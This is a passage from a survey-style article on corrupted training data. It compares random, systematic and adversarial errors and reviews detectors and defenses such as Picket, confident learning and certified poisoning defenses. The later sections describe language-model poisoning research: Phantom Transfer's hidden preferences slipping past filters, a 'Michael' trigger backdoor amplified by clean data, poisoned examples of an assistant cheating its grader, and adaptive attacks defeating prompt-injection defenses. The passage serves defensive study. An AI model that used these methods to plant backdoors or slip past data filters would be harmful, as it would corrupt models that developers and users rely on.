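The errors that SAVAGE finds are called "adversarial", although they don't involve anyone who wants the model to fail. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines* distinguishes them from poisoning by the limits on each search. A poisoning attack usually has to be hard to notice but doesn't need to resemble a real fault, so it could move thousands of values by a tiny amount. SAVAGE's errors have to resemble real faults but can be obvious, such as a column left blank for half the diabetic patients.

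The word "adversarial" can therefore describe either a source that intends harm or an analysis that assumes the worst. Kearns and Li used it in the second sense when they used an adversary to model failing hardware. A developer can reasonably want a worst-case guarantee against accidents, and regulators may too. As *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines* notes, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle, a requirement that covers more than attacks.

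### Three practical tests

An old way to tell random noise from systematic noise is to repeat the measurement. Repeated readings vary if the noise is random, but they don't reveal a constant error. To find one, you have to compare the readings with those of a second, trusted instrument.

Repetition can also be a misleading test for random noise. The inconsistent raters in Ghafouri and colleagues' study seemed to be answering at random, yet as a group they leaned towards lower harm ratings. Once someone records a random error, such as a slip in an answer key, it looks like a repeatable fault during training.

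Another test is to try to predict the errors from the other fields, as the census survey did for missing entries. This works best for gaps, which are easy to see. To predict wrong values, the engineer must already have found some of them. A failed prediction doesn't prove that the errors are random. With the thermometer that drops out 30% of the time on hot machines, even someone who knew every true temperature would do best to guess "not missing" for each machine, and would find none of the gaps. Comparing the rate of gaps between hot and cool machines would reveal the pattern, but this isn't possible if the temperature is the lost value and nothing else in the record is related to it.

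Predictability is also a poor guide to intent. Anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can predict its false labels perfectly, which makes them look like a systematic fault. But if an attacker picks rows at random, there is no pattern to which rows are corrupt.

The remaining test, whether the harm depends on the model, does not reliably separate attacks from accidents. Attackers usually target a particular model, but the harm from accidents can depend on the model too. In Picket's experiments on wine data, strong random noise hurt logistic regression much more than a neural network. Some attacks also work on almost any model, as the 250 poisoned documents did at every model size tested. SAVAGE relies on attacks transferring between models. On large datasets, it searches for harmful errors using a stand-in that needs less computation than the real system, then applies those errors to the real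 one. Using the stand-in makes the search more than ten times as fast.

### What would settle the question

If the cause of corruption matters in its own right, knowing it should improve the repair even when the change to the data is already known. Whether knowing the cause helps depends on how much "the change to the data" includes.

The clean and corrupted distributions alone are not enough to show how the labels were corrupted. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 identical machines failed but the records show 4,000 failures. The technicians may have counted 1,000 routine stoppages as failures and missed no real ones, or they may have missed 300 failures and reported 1,300 false ones. The totals are the same, but rechecking only the machines labelled "failed" would correct every error in the first case and miss the 300 unrecorded failures in the second. Asking the technicians how they filled in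 the forms could show which happened.

Here the cause is useful as evidence about the kernel. Once the kernel is known, the cause adds nothing in the mathematics of Iacovissi and colleagues, because two sources with the same kernel require the same correction. This holds only for data that has already been collected, because sources that share a kernel today, such as the misread codes and the bribed technician, may not share one next month.

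An experiment could test whether knowing the cause of corruption helps beyond knowing its effect. Two teams would get the same corrupted data and the same kernel, but only one would learn the cause. Both would repair the data and retrain the model, and then the source would corrupt a new batch. A broken instrument would corrupt it the same way as before, while an attacker would adapt to the repair. The teams should do equally well on the first batch. If the informed team does better on the second, knowing the cause helped in a way that no description of the first batch could.

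Even that result might not show that intent is what matters. An attacker who posts poisoned documents online and never returns intends harm but doesn't adapt. Corruption can also adapt without anyone intending it to. In the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, a faulty grader accepted more and more wrong answers because the model in training learned to produce the ones it accepted. Intent would still matter to a lawyer, but an engineer may learn more by changing the model or the filter and checking whether the errors change in response.

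## What signals reveal each kind in training data

Filtering removes suspicious examples before a model is trained. The true values are unavailable, so a filter has to use traces that corruption leaves in the recorded data. A random error is usually inconsistent with the rest of its record. Systematic errors are consistent with one another and can look normal, so finding them often requires a reference from outside the data. Poisoned records tend to cluster, and models learn them unusually fast.

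Suppose hot machines in the factory usually shake. If a random error changes a shaking machine's recorded temperature from 95 degrees to 20, the temperature no longer fits the vibration. If all of one supplier's thermometers read five degrees high, that supplier's records are consistent with one another, and a model that predicts temperature partly from the supplier's name will learn to predict the inflated readings. If someone plants 500 nearly identical records, a model needs little training to predict them.

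### How Picket filters a training set

Picket filters training data with the same kind of network it uses to check queries, which predicts each field of a record from the others. For a number, the reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the recorded value. For a category, the network chooses between the recorded value and four others drawn at random, and the loss is high if it gives the recorded one a low probability. The filter needs no examples that people have marked as clean or corrupt, but Liu and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the records are corrupt. The procedure has five steps:

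1. Train the network on all the records for 50 passes through the data.
2. Train it for 20 more passes, and record the average loss for each field of each record.
3. Divide each of these losses by the median loss for the same field, and add up the results for each record.
4. Remove the records with very high or very low totals.
5. Train the network on the remaining records until it stops improving.

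The developer then trains the actual model on the remaining records too.

Suppose the median losses are 0.3 for temperature, 0.2 for vibration and 0.4 for age. A typical row has exactly these losses and scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A row with losses of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 has a temperature that doesn't fit, and it scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. A row with a loss of 0.1 in every field scores 0.33 + 0.5 + 0.25, or about 1.1. With thresholds of 1.5 and 4.5, the filter would keep the typical row and remove the other two.

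Dividing each field's loss by its median puts all the fields on the same scale, so a field that is hard to predict doesn't dominate the total. A few extreme losses hardly change the median. A random error often raises several losses at once, because a wrong temperature also worsens the predictions of vibration and age.

The network typically needs 100 to 500 passes to finish training, and by then it may have fitted the corrupt records too. In all three tests that compared early and late filtering, losses from early in training separated corrupt records from clean ones better than later losses did.

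The low threshold is meant to catch poisoned records. Liu and colleagues argue that these records have to concentrate in a few places to be effective while appearing normal. Similar records push the network in the same direction during training, so their losses fall quickly. However, repetition can produce low losses without any malicious intent. Genuine duplicates could score just as low, and so could records from a faulty instrument that keeps storing the same default values.

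A developer who has a fairly clean set of records can set the thresholds so that the filter wrongly removes at most, say, 5% of that set. Otherwise, Liu and colleagues recommend plotting a histogram of the scores and cutting off unusual peaks and thin tails.

The method works only if the fields are related. If temperature, vibration and age were unrelated, no combination of them would be inconsistent. In tests on artificial data with ten fields, Picket detected errors better when the fields depended more strongly on one another, but the strength of the dependence made no difference to three other methods.

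### How well it detects each kind

The table shows the AUC for separating corrupt records from clean ones when 20% of records contained medium-strength noise. RVAE is an earlier neural network for finding outliers in tables that mix numbers and categories.

| Dataset | Picket, random | Picket, systematic | RVAE, random | RVAE, systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
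| Adult | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Restaurant | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Marketing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Titanic | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Alarm | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Picket's score fell most on Alarm, a dataset of 1,000 records with 36 fields, from 0.958 for random noise to 0.797 for systematic noise. It also fell on Marketing, which has only categorical fields. This is likely because the network can learn a fixed substitution as a pattern.

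In these tests, 30% of the values in each corrupt record were wrong, or 6% of all values. If a column has ten categories and the other fields determine the correct one, a random error can produce any of the nine wrong categories, so each appears about 0.7% of the time. A fixed substitution always produces the same wrong category, which appears 6% of the time. For a network that has learned these frequencies, the loss, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability, is 5.0 for the random error, 2.8 for the systematic one and 0.06 for a correct value. If the fault affected every record in some recognizable group, the wrong value would be as predictable as a correct one, and the loss could not distinguish them.

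In the Wine dataset, unlike the others, systematic errors were easier to find than random ones. All its fields are numeric, and every systematic error moved a value by exactly three standard deviations. The random errors had a typical size of three standard deviations, but about a quarter of errors drawn this way are smaller than one. The systematic errors were also in scattered cells, so each wrong value was still inconsistent with the rest of its record.

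On the Wine data, Picket detected the poisoned records with an AUC of about 0.98 or higher, whichever model the attack targeted. Isolation forest, a simple method that looks for records a few random splits can separate from the rest, did almost as well, so the poisoned records must have looked somewhat unusual. On the pulsar data, isolation forest was poor at detecting the poisoned records, while Picket still did well.

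Every method was near chance on Food, the dataset in which people had marked the real errors by hand. Picket scored 0.55, and the others scored 0.51 or 0.52. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how slight the errors were. Picket scored 0.90 when the Restaurant data contained artificial versions of everyday errors, such as typos and missing values. Food is only one dataset, but the contrast suggests that tests with artificial errors can make a detector look better than it is in practice.

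### Accuracy after filtering

Filtering helped most against poisoning. On the poisoned Wine data, filtering with thresholds from the histogram raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 68.5% to 75.0%, compared with 75.5% for clean data. On the pulsar data, filtering raised accuracy from 88.1% to 93.4%, compared with 94.4% for clean data.

These thresholds relied on a peak in the scores, which is easy to find when a fifth of the records are poisoned. The 250 poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues made up less than 0.004% of the training text, too few to form a visible peak in a histogram of the whole dataset's scores.

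When the filter removed a fixed 20% of the records, which was the true share of poison, accuracy on the Wine dataset was only 73.1%. If a filter removes exactly as many records as are poisoned, each clean record it removes by mistake leaves a poisoned one in the data.

Large accidental errors were also easy to deal with. Strong random noise lowered accuracy on the Wine dataset from 74.6% to 68.6%. Removing a fifth of the records with Picket restored it to 74.2%, and three simpler or older filters restored it to about 74%. With strong systematic noise, Picket raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5%.

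When noise had done little harm, filtering could make a model worse. On the Titanic data with weak systematic noise, filtering lowered a neural network's accuracy from 80.1% to 76.0%. The dataset covers only 891 passengers, so losing a fifth of the records matters. On the Food data, filtering with Picket raised logistic regression's accuracy by 1 point but lowered a support vector machine's by 3. Liu and colleagues also found that random noise sometimes acted as regularization, so removing the noise removed that benefit.

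*Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of data quality, reports that fixing only well-defined errors before training does not necessarily improve accuracy, and that cleaning chosen specifically to improve the model works better.

### Whose clean records the filter removes

A filter that looks for unusual records will also remove correct records of unusual people. Liu and colleagues measured this by splitting people on one field at a time into a majority, with the most common values, and a minority. They compared the share of each group's clean records that the filter kept. The table shows how many percentage points lower the minority's share was when the data contained systematic noise. A negative number means the filter kept a larger share of the minority's clean records.

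| Dataset and field | Isolation forest | RVAE | Picket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, language | 59.8 | 15.6 | 47.9 |
| Marketing, marital status | 5.4 | 4.2 | 20.3 |
| Marketing, ethnicity | 19.2 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| Marketing, age | −9.0 | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| Adult, marital status | 31.6 | −0.3 | 25.2 |
| Adult, race | 41.2 | 0.9 | 7.2 |

The gap between the shares of clean majority and minority records that Picket kept was below 8 percentage points for nine of the 12 fields tested. For language, the gap was 48 points, so if Picket kept 92% of the majority's clean records, it kept only 44% of the minority's.

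Picket's division by the median may make this worse. Suppose 92% of households speak English, 8% speak Spanish, and nothing else in the record indicates the language. A network that has learned these frequencies has a log loss of 0.08 for an English-speaking household and 2.5 for a Spanish-speaking one. The median loss is 0.08, so dividing by it raises the Spanish-speaking household's loss to about 30. A record with 13 fields typically scores 13, and one correct but uncommon answer raises that to about 42.

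A model trained on the filtered data learns from fewer examples of the minority. Its overall accuracy may hardly change, so a developer would have to compare removal rates by group to notice the problem.

### Comparing labels with predictions

Picket compares features with one another and ignores the labels. Most detectors of wrong labels train a model and look for examples whose label differs from the model's prediction.

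The best-known method is confident learning. It usually splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so no model checks labels it was trained on. For each class, it averages the predicted probability of that class over the examples labeled with it. If this average is 0.8 for "failed", a machine labeled "did not fail" is suspect when its predicted probability of failure exceeds 0.8. Confident learning counts the suspects to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong. One version then removes that many examples, starting with those whose labels have the lowest predicted probability.

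In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), Pickler, Kamassury and Silva compared confident learning with methods that track a single model during training. They had each method flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, then measured the percentage of wrong labels it missed. In the table, "paired" errors always replace a given class with the same wrong class. "Final loss" ranks examples by their loss at the end of training. "Average margin" averages the predicted probabilities over all of training, then compares the label's probability with that of the most probable other class.

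| Data and wrong labels | Confident learning | Final loss | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 9.3 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% paired | 33.1 | 13.3 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% random | 13.7 | 12.6 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% paired | 63.1 | 49.3 | 17.7 |
| Clothing1M, 38% real errors | 38.4 | 32.3 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N, 19% real errors | 44.7 | 43.8 | 35.1 |

Paired errors are harder for most methods to find than random ones, because the model learns to give the wrong class some probability. If 20% of cat photographs are labeled "dog", a model may give a cat a 20% probability of being a dog. The correct label of a blurry photograph may also get only 20%, with the rest spread thinly over many classes. The margin between the label's probability and that of the most likely other class distinguishes the two cases. For the mislabeled cat, "cat" is far more probable than "dog",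 while no other class is more probable than the blurry photograph's correct label.

Even the best methods missed more than a quarter of the real errors in the last two datasets. The methods in this comparison also used the number of wrong labels in the data, which someone cleaning real data wouldn't know.

Results on tabular data varied even more. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the average margin missed 0.2% of the wrong labels in a mushroom dataset and 31% in a dataset of fetal heart recordings. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) therefore combines several detectors and uses the dataset's characteristics to learn how much weight to give each.

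### Wrong labels that a model has already learned

Training for too long destroys most of these signals. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained image models on human labels, 39.4% of which were wrong. After two passes through the data, the models' predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels, almost exactly the share that were wrong. After 40 passes, they disagreed with only 0.6%, because the models had memorized the wrong labels.

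Li and colleagues found a trace that survives memorization. The gradient of an example's loss shows how training on the example would change the model. For a label with predicted probability p, the gradient is

−(1 − p) × d,

where d is a direction that depends on the image and the label. As the model memorizes the label, p approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks towards zero. Dividing the gradient by its total size cancels the factor 1 − p and leaves only the pattern of where the example would change the model.

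The pattern for a cat labeled "dog" doesn't match the average pattern of examples labeled "dog". The method finds the other class that the pattern resembles most, recalculates the pattern with that class as the label, and flags the example if the new label fits better. On the noisiest human labels, the patterns separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 after memorization, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the loss and two other scores.

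Confident learning ranked examples slightly better than the gradient method, with an average AUC of 0.969 compared with 0.958. But its four extra training runs took about 23 minutes, while the gradient method took 14 seconds. The gradient method's flags were also correct more often (94% compared with 85%). Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by an average of 11.5 points.

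Structured errors were again harder to find. In a test with 1,000 classes, the gradient method found 97% of the labels changed to a random species but only 49% of those changed to a related one. On human labels for 100 classes, it found 54% of the mistakes between unrelated classes and 28% of those between related ones.

### When the labels follow a wrong convention

An audit of RVL-CDIP, a standard collection of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco lawsuits, shows that automatic detection can fail badly on systematic errors. The original release sorted the pages into 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice, but never defined them. Larson and Leach (2026) wrote definitions in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, and seven student volunteers then spent about two years checking every page. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong.

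The errors were concentrated in certain categories, with 1.5% of labels wrong among résumés and 31% among letters. They also had a direction, since 84% of the pages wrongly labeled "letter" were memos.

Larson and Leach then tested confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using 11 models. Their review found that 11.8% of these labels were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated the share at 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model, and found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels. The most accurate model found the fewest. Its accuracy partly reflects how well it reproduces the labels, including the wrong ones.

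Li and colleagues give an identity that explains the low counts:

share flagged = true share × recall / precision,

where recall is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flags that are right. For the most accurate model, this gives 11.8% × 0.105 / 0.571, or 2.2%. A detector with low recall will therefore report a fairly clean dataset even if its individual flags are good. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), which deals with medical images, also found that confident learning gains precision at a large cost in recall.

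In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the number of labels that confident learning flagged was 93% of the number that were wrong. Those errors were random flips or the mistakes of individual annotators and websites, while many of the errors in RVL-CDIP came from category boundaries that nobody had defined. These boundary errors recur in both the training and test data, so a model learns them as if they were correct.

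One example of systematic noise is a placeholder page that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". It belongs to no category, but most copies have the label "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 copies in the test set. For 43 of these copies, the prediction matched the wrong label, so a detector that looks for disagreement between predictions and labels would miss them.

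### References from outside the data

The simplest outside reference is a written rule. Whang and colleagues describe platforms that check data against a schema, which can state the type and permitted range of each field. A rule that temperatures must lie between −20 and 150 degrees catches a missing value recorded as 99999, but it doesn't catch readings from a thermometer that reads five degrees too high.

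A second source can reveal an error if it doesn't share the fault. A majority vote among technicians doesn't help if they all misread the same error code, as with the language-model graders that made the same mistakes. A supplier's repair invoices might be a better check than another technician.

A developer can also have experts audit a random sample and compare error rates by group, since systematic and random noise can produce the same overall error rate. In the earlier example, a technician mislabeled 60% of the 800 machines that one supplier had provided, out of the factory's 10,000. A random audit of 200 machines would include about 16 from that supplier. About 10 of those would have wrong labels, and none of the other 184 would. If the same number of errors were scattered evenly across all the machines, the audit would also find about 10, but probably at most one among the supplier's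 machines.

In RVL-CDIP, a check of 1,000 training pages from each category put the share of bad labels at 9.8%, close to the 10.45% found in a later review of all the training pages. Some patterns became visible only in the full review, such as press releases being labeled both as "news article" and as "presentation", and more often as the second. Training on the corrected labels raised every retrained model's average accuracy across categories on documents from other sources, by 1.6 to 9.6 points.

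Expert labels can also be wrong. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* cites radiologist error rates of 3% to 5% in everyday practice and nearly 25% disagreement between radiologists on some tasks. Auditors also need the right label definitions. If they shared the original annotators' confusion about letters and memos, they would approve the same wrong labels.

### Valuing records

Data valuation scores each record by how much it contributes to training, not by whether it is wrong. The most direct method is to retrain the model without the record and measure how much performance changes, but this is slow. Many faster methods use the loss, on the assumption that a model can learn most from high-loss examples. *SAVA* (Kessler, Le and Nguyen, 2024) points out that such methods can prioritize records with wrong labels or corrupted features. A filter that removes high-loss records would therefore discard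 some of the records these methods value most.

With both uses of the loss, a mislabeled example can look the same as a hard one with a correct label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a benchmark of images that models had misclassified, and a human check found that about 41% of a sample had wrong labels. Many of the others were presumably hard images with correct labels, which are valuable for training.

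SAVA and its predecessor, LAVA, compare the training data with a smaller set that people have checked, instead of using a model's loss. They calculate the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other, called the optimal transport distance. The distance between two records combines the difference in their features with a penalty if records with those two labels usually differ. Each training record's score shows how the optimal transport distance would change if that record had slightly more weight. The records that would increase it most are the first candidates for removal.

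If a hot, shaking machine is wrongly labeled "did not fail", its record has features similar to those in checked records of failed machines, but matching it to them adds the label penalty. It can be matched to healthy machines without that penalty, but only with a large change in its features. The record increases the distance in both cases.

LAVA compares all the data at once, which takes at least 74 gigabytes of memory for 100,000 training records and an equally large checked set, and about 7,450 gigabytes for a million of each. SAVA compares the data in batches. Kessler and colleagues report that it performs about as well as LAVA and can handle datasets 100 times larger.

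A checked set can in principle reveal a systematic error that looks normal within the training data, since the faulty records would all lie some distance from the checked ones. Small shifts may still go undetected, because the optimal transport distance is insensitive to small differences. The checked set must also include every group the model will serve. If it contains no Spanish-speaking households, correct records from them will look like corruption here too.

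## Whether detection survives an attacker who knows the detector

Unlike a faulty thermometer, an attacker can study a filter and change the poisoned data to get past it. According to *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a new filter, the central difficulty of poison detection is that an attacker can try to remove whatever feature a detector relies on while keeping the harmful effect.

A detector's good test scores are weaker evidence that it will catch attacks than that it will catch accidental errors. Picket found poisoned records partly by their low losses, but the poison in that test targeted the model, not the filter. A detector is more likely to keep working when the attack needs the feature that gives it away. If poisoned records have to cluster to do harm, as Liu and colleagues argue, an attacker who spreads them out to avoid detection also weakens the attack.

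### Filters that failed against coordinated poison

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested whether poisoned data designed to pass filters could still harm a model. The attacker could add records amounting to 3% of the training set. Each of five filters then removed the 5% of records in each class that looked most unusual by its own measure, such as loss or distance from the class average. Despite the filters, a linear classifier's error rose from 3% to 24% on spam detection in Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. Older attacks not designed to evade filters failed against the same five.

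The attacker in these tests had large advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The damage varied between datasets. One attack raised the error to 23% on spam but only from 1% to 8% on pictures of dogs and fish, and it hardly affected the recognition of handwritten ones and sevens.

Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently. A chance error usually produces a record unlike any other, but an attacker writes all the poisoned records and can coordinate them so that each looks normal. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) makes the same point about common filters, which assume that poisoned records are far from clean ones.

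### Detectors of altered queries and the adaptive test

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors of evasion attacks on image classifiers and evaded all of them. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about it, but an attacker who did know succeeded every time with changes to the images that were only about 10% larger. Five of the ten detectors made the model no harder to attack. An attacker who knew a detector's design but had no access to the trained version could also succeed by practicing on a copy.

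The testing standard that followed is the adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as an attack built after the defense is completely specified, using full knowledge of it. If the developer then changes the defense, the test has to start again.

Adaptive tests are easy to do badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that defeated 13 published defenses whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks adapted to 12 defenses against manipulated prompts for language models. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original tests had reported almost no successful attacks. An adaptive test is conclusive only when it breaks the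 defense, because an attack that fails may just have been weak.

### Poisoned data for language models

Recent results on poisoned language-model data are mixed. The strongest evidence against filters comes from *Phantom Transfer*. Researchers instructed a model to favor a target such as the United Kingdom, collected short, ordinary-looking answers from it, and removed visible references to the target. Other models trained on these answers also came to favor the target.

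The main filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same rate at which they wrongly flagged clean ones. One of these filters was a language model that had a full description of the attack. Similar filters caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset. The catch rate was low partly because the researchers had already discarded answers that a similar filter flagged, but an attacker who knows the filter can do the same. Having another model rewrite every answer weakened the poisoning's effect in most cases but did not remove it.

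In the main experiments, every example in these datasets was poisoned, as if an attacker had supplied the whole fine-tuning set. Filters that look for a suspicious minority therefore had no clean majority to use for comparison. But a backdoored version in which half of the examples were clean also survived both the informed judge and the rewriting.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, also found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers don't want.

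Detectors that examine the trained model have done better in some tests. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for insecure code that a model has learned to write. In tests on one model, with between 0.2% and 5% of 80,000 examples poisoned, no amount of poison was enough for the attack to work but too little for the scanner to detect. The scanner's success rose with the attack's, because the scanner looks for the behavior that the attacker wants.

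*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a detector that looks for text that recurs in a suspect model's answers but not in the original model's. Attackers who knew this principle poisoned twelve models. In ten of them, the attack's success rate fell below 60%. The detector caught the other two, one only narrowly. The paper says these results do not prove that the detector can resist such attackers, because most of the attacks had stopped working well and the attackers didn't know the detector's final settings.

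### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Even a large amount of clean data may not make undetected poison harmless. The 250-document study found that more clean text gives little protection against a simple backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) later found that clean data can even create a backdoor that the poison alone does not.

In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the first model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the Qwen model answered in German 72% of the time when a question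 mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

Longer training does not explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time. The table shows how often models showed the unwanted behavior when the trigger was present.

| Behavior | Poisoned data alone (%) | With clean data (%) |
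|---|---|---|
| Qwen answers in German | 0 | 72.0 |
| Gemma answers in German | 0 | 98.7 |
| Qwen writes like a person from the 19th century | 8.1 | 71.9 |
| Qwen gives misaligned answers | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| A small classifier reads other digits as 7 | 9.8 | 60.5 |

In the experiment on misaligned answers, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on its grading criteria, under a prompt that asked only for a passing grade. Every training set had 970 examples, so the 20% poisoned mixture contained a fifth as much poison as the fully poisoned set, but it had a larger effect. With an ordinary prompt, the rate of misaligned answers was 4.5%, close to that of the untrained model.

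The proposed explanation is that clean data removes an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears with the task of writing number lists. The model could associate German with either, but in training it tends to associate German with the task, because the task shapes the whole example. That association has no visible effect on ordinary questions, which don't involve number lists. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, so the name becomes the better predictor of German.

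Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model. Let n_p and n_c be the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and let q measure how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The model starts out as if it had already seen a examples of the task alone and c examples of the trigger alone, all without the unwanted trait. The share of the trait that the trigger brings out is then

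L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

With the illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%.

Here the clean examples change what a model learns from the poisoned ones. A developer therefore can't rely on clean data to dilute the poison, because dilution assumes that each poisoned example has a fixed effect that clean examples can outweigh. If the developer tested the suspicious lists by training a model on them alone, the model would produce no German, and the developer might approve them.

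The effect has limits. In the German experiment, general instruction data could not replace the matching clean lists, and Qwen needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. The language models were small, and the experiments covered fine-tuning, not training from scratch. Dilution does weaken some other attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, the attack's success depended on the percentage of data that was poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

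### A certified limit on damage

Some defenses have a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defense. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) derived such a guarantee for a filter followed by ordinary training in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. The proof uses a loss that is never negative and is at least 1 for every wrong answer.

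Suppose the factory has 10,000 clean records and an attacker adds 300. The engineers find a reference model with an average loss of 0.05 on the clean records, and check that no record the filter would accept can give it a loss above 2. The reference model's total loss on all the data is then at most 10,000 × 0.05 + 300 × 2 = 1,100. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total is also at most 1,100, whatever the 300 records contain. Each misclassified record has a loss of at least 1, so even if all of that loss falls on clean records, the model gets at most 1,100 of them wrong, or 11%.

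In general, the limit is the reference model's average loss on clean data plus ε times the largest loss the filter accepts, where ε is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. If the filter accepted records with a loss of up to 10, the limit in the example would be 35%. One extreme record can count as much in training as many ordinary mistakes, which helps explain how 3% poison could raise the error on spam by 21 points.

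The proof assumes that performance on the training data carries over to new data, that the filter removes few important clean records, and that training finds the lowest loss. The last assumption is realistic for linear classifiers but not for deep networks. The proof also limits only average error, so a rarely triggered backdoor could stay within that limit.

Steinhardt and colleagues used filters that remove records far from the center of their class, and the results depended heavily on whether poison could affect the filter itself. When the filter used the true centers, the certified error with 30% poison was at most 7% for handwritten ones and sevens and 10% for dogs and fish. When the filter calculated the centers from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error on the digits to 40%. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even when the filter used the true centers.

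### A certified vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defense that works with any classifier and does not need to find the poison. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and returns the majority vote. As *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) explains, a fixed rule assigns each record to a part using only the record's own content. An added record therefore affects only one model and at most one vote.

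Suppose the factory trains 100 models, and for a certain machine 70 vote "will fail" and 30 vote "will not fail". If an attacker adds 19 records and each switches one vote to "will not fail", the result is 51 to 49 and the answer is still "will fail". A twentieth record could produce a tie. Altering a record amounts to deleting one and adding another, which can change two votes, so the guarantee covers only nine altered records.

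The guarantee applies to each prediction separately and is weak when the models' vote is close. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Harder tasks need more data per model, so the developer can't split the data as finely. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record in several models.

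*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger can't fool models trained on clean data. But to guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer would need to lead by more than 500 votes. A developer would have to train at least 501 models, each on about 0.2% of the data, and run them all for every query. That is impractical for large language models, whose free-text answers are also hard to put to a vote.

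### Robust estimators

A robust estimator limits the damage by looking for the distortion that an attack has to cause. Suppose clean records have a variance of 1 in every direction, and 5% of the data are false records that lie at a distance D from the clean average in one direction. The false records move the average by 0.05D and change the variance in that direction to about 0.95 + 0.0475D². At D = 10, the average moves by 0.5 and the variance rises to 5.7, which is easy to notice. At D = 1, the variance hardly changes, but the average moves by only 0.05. An attacker who knows about the check can hide the false records only by moving them closer to the clean average, which makes them less harmful.

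The method assumes that most records are clean and that their normal variance is known. A group of machines with correct but unusual records can also raise the variance, so the estimator may remove those records. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists related methods among training-time defenses, which require access to the training process.

A filter that protects an average does not necessarily stop a model from learning a hidden preference. *Phantom Transfer* tested SPECTRE, a filter based on robust statistics. A GPT-4.1 Mini model trained on the filtered data still named the attacker's target as its favorite in 36% to 82% of answers, depending on the target, compared with 36% to 78% when a tenth of the data was removed at random. However, SPECTRE assumes that most of the data is clean, and all of the data in this test was poisoned.

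### Control over where data comes from

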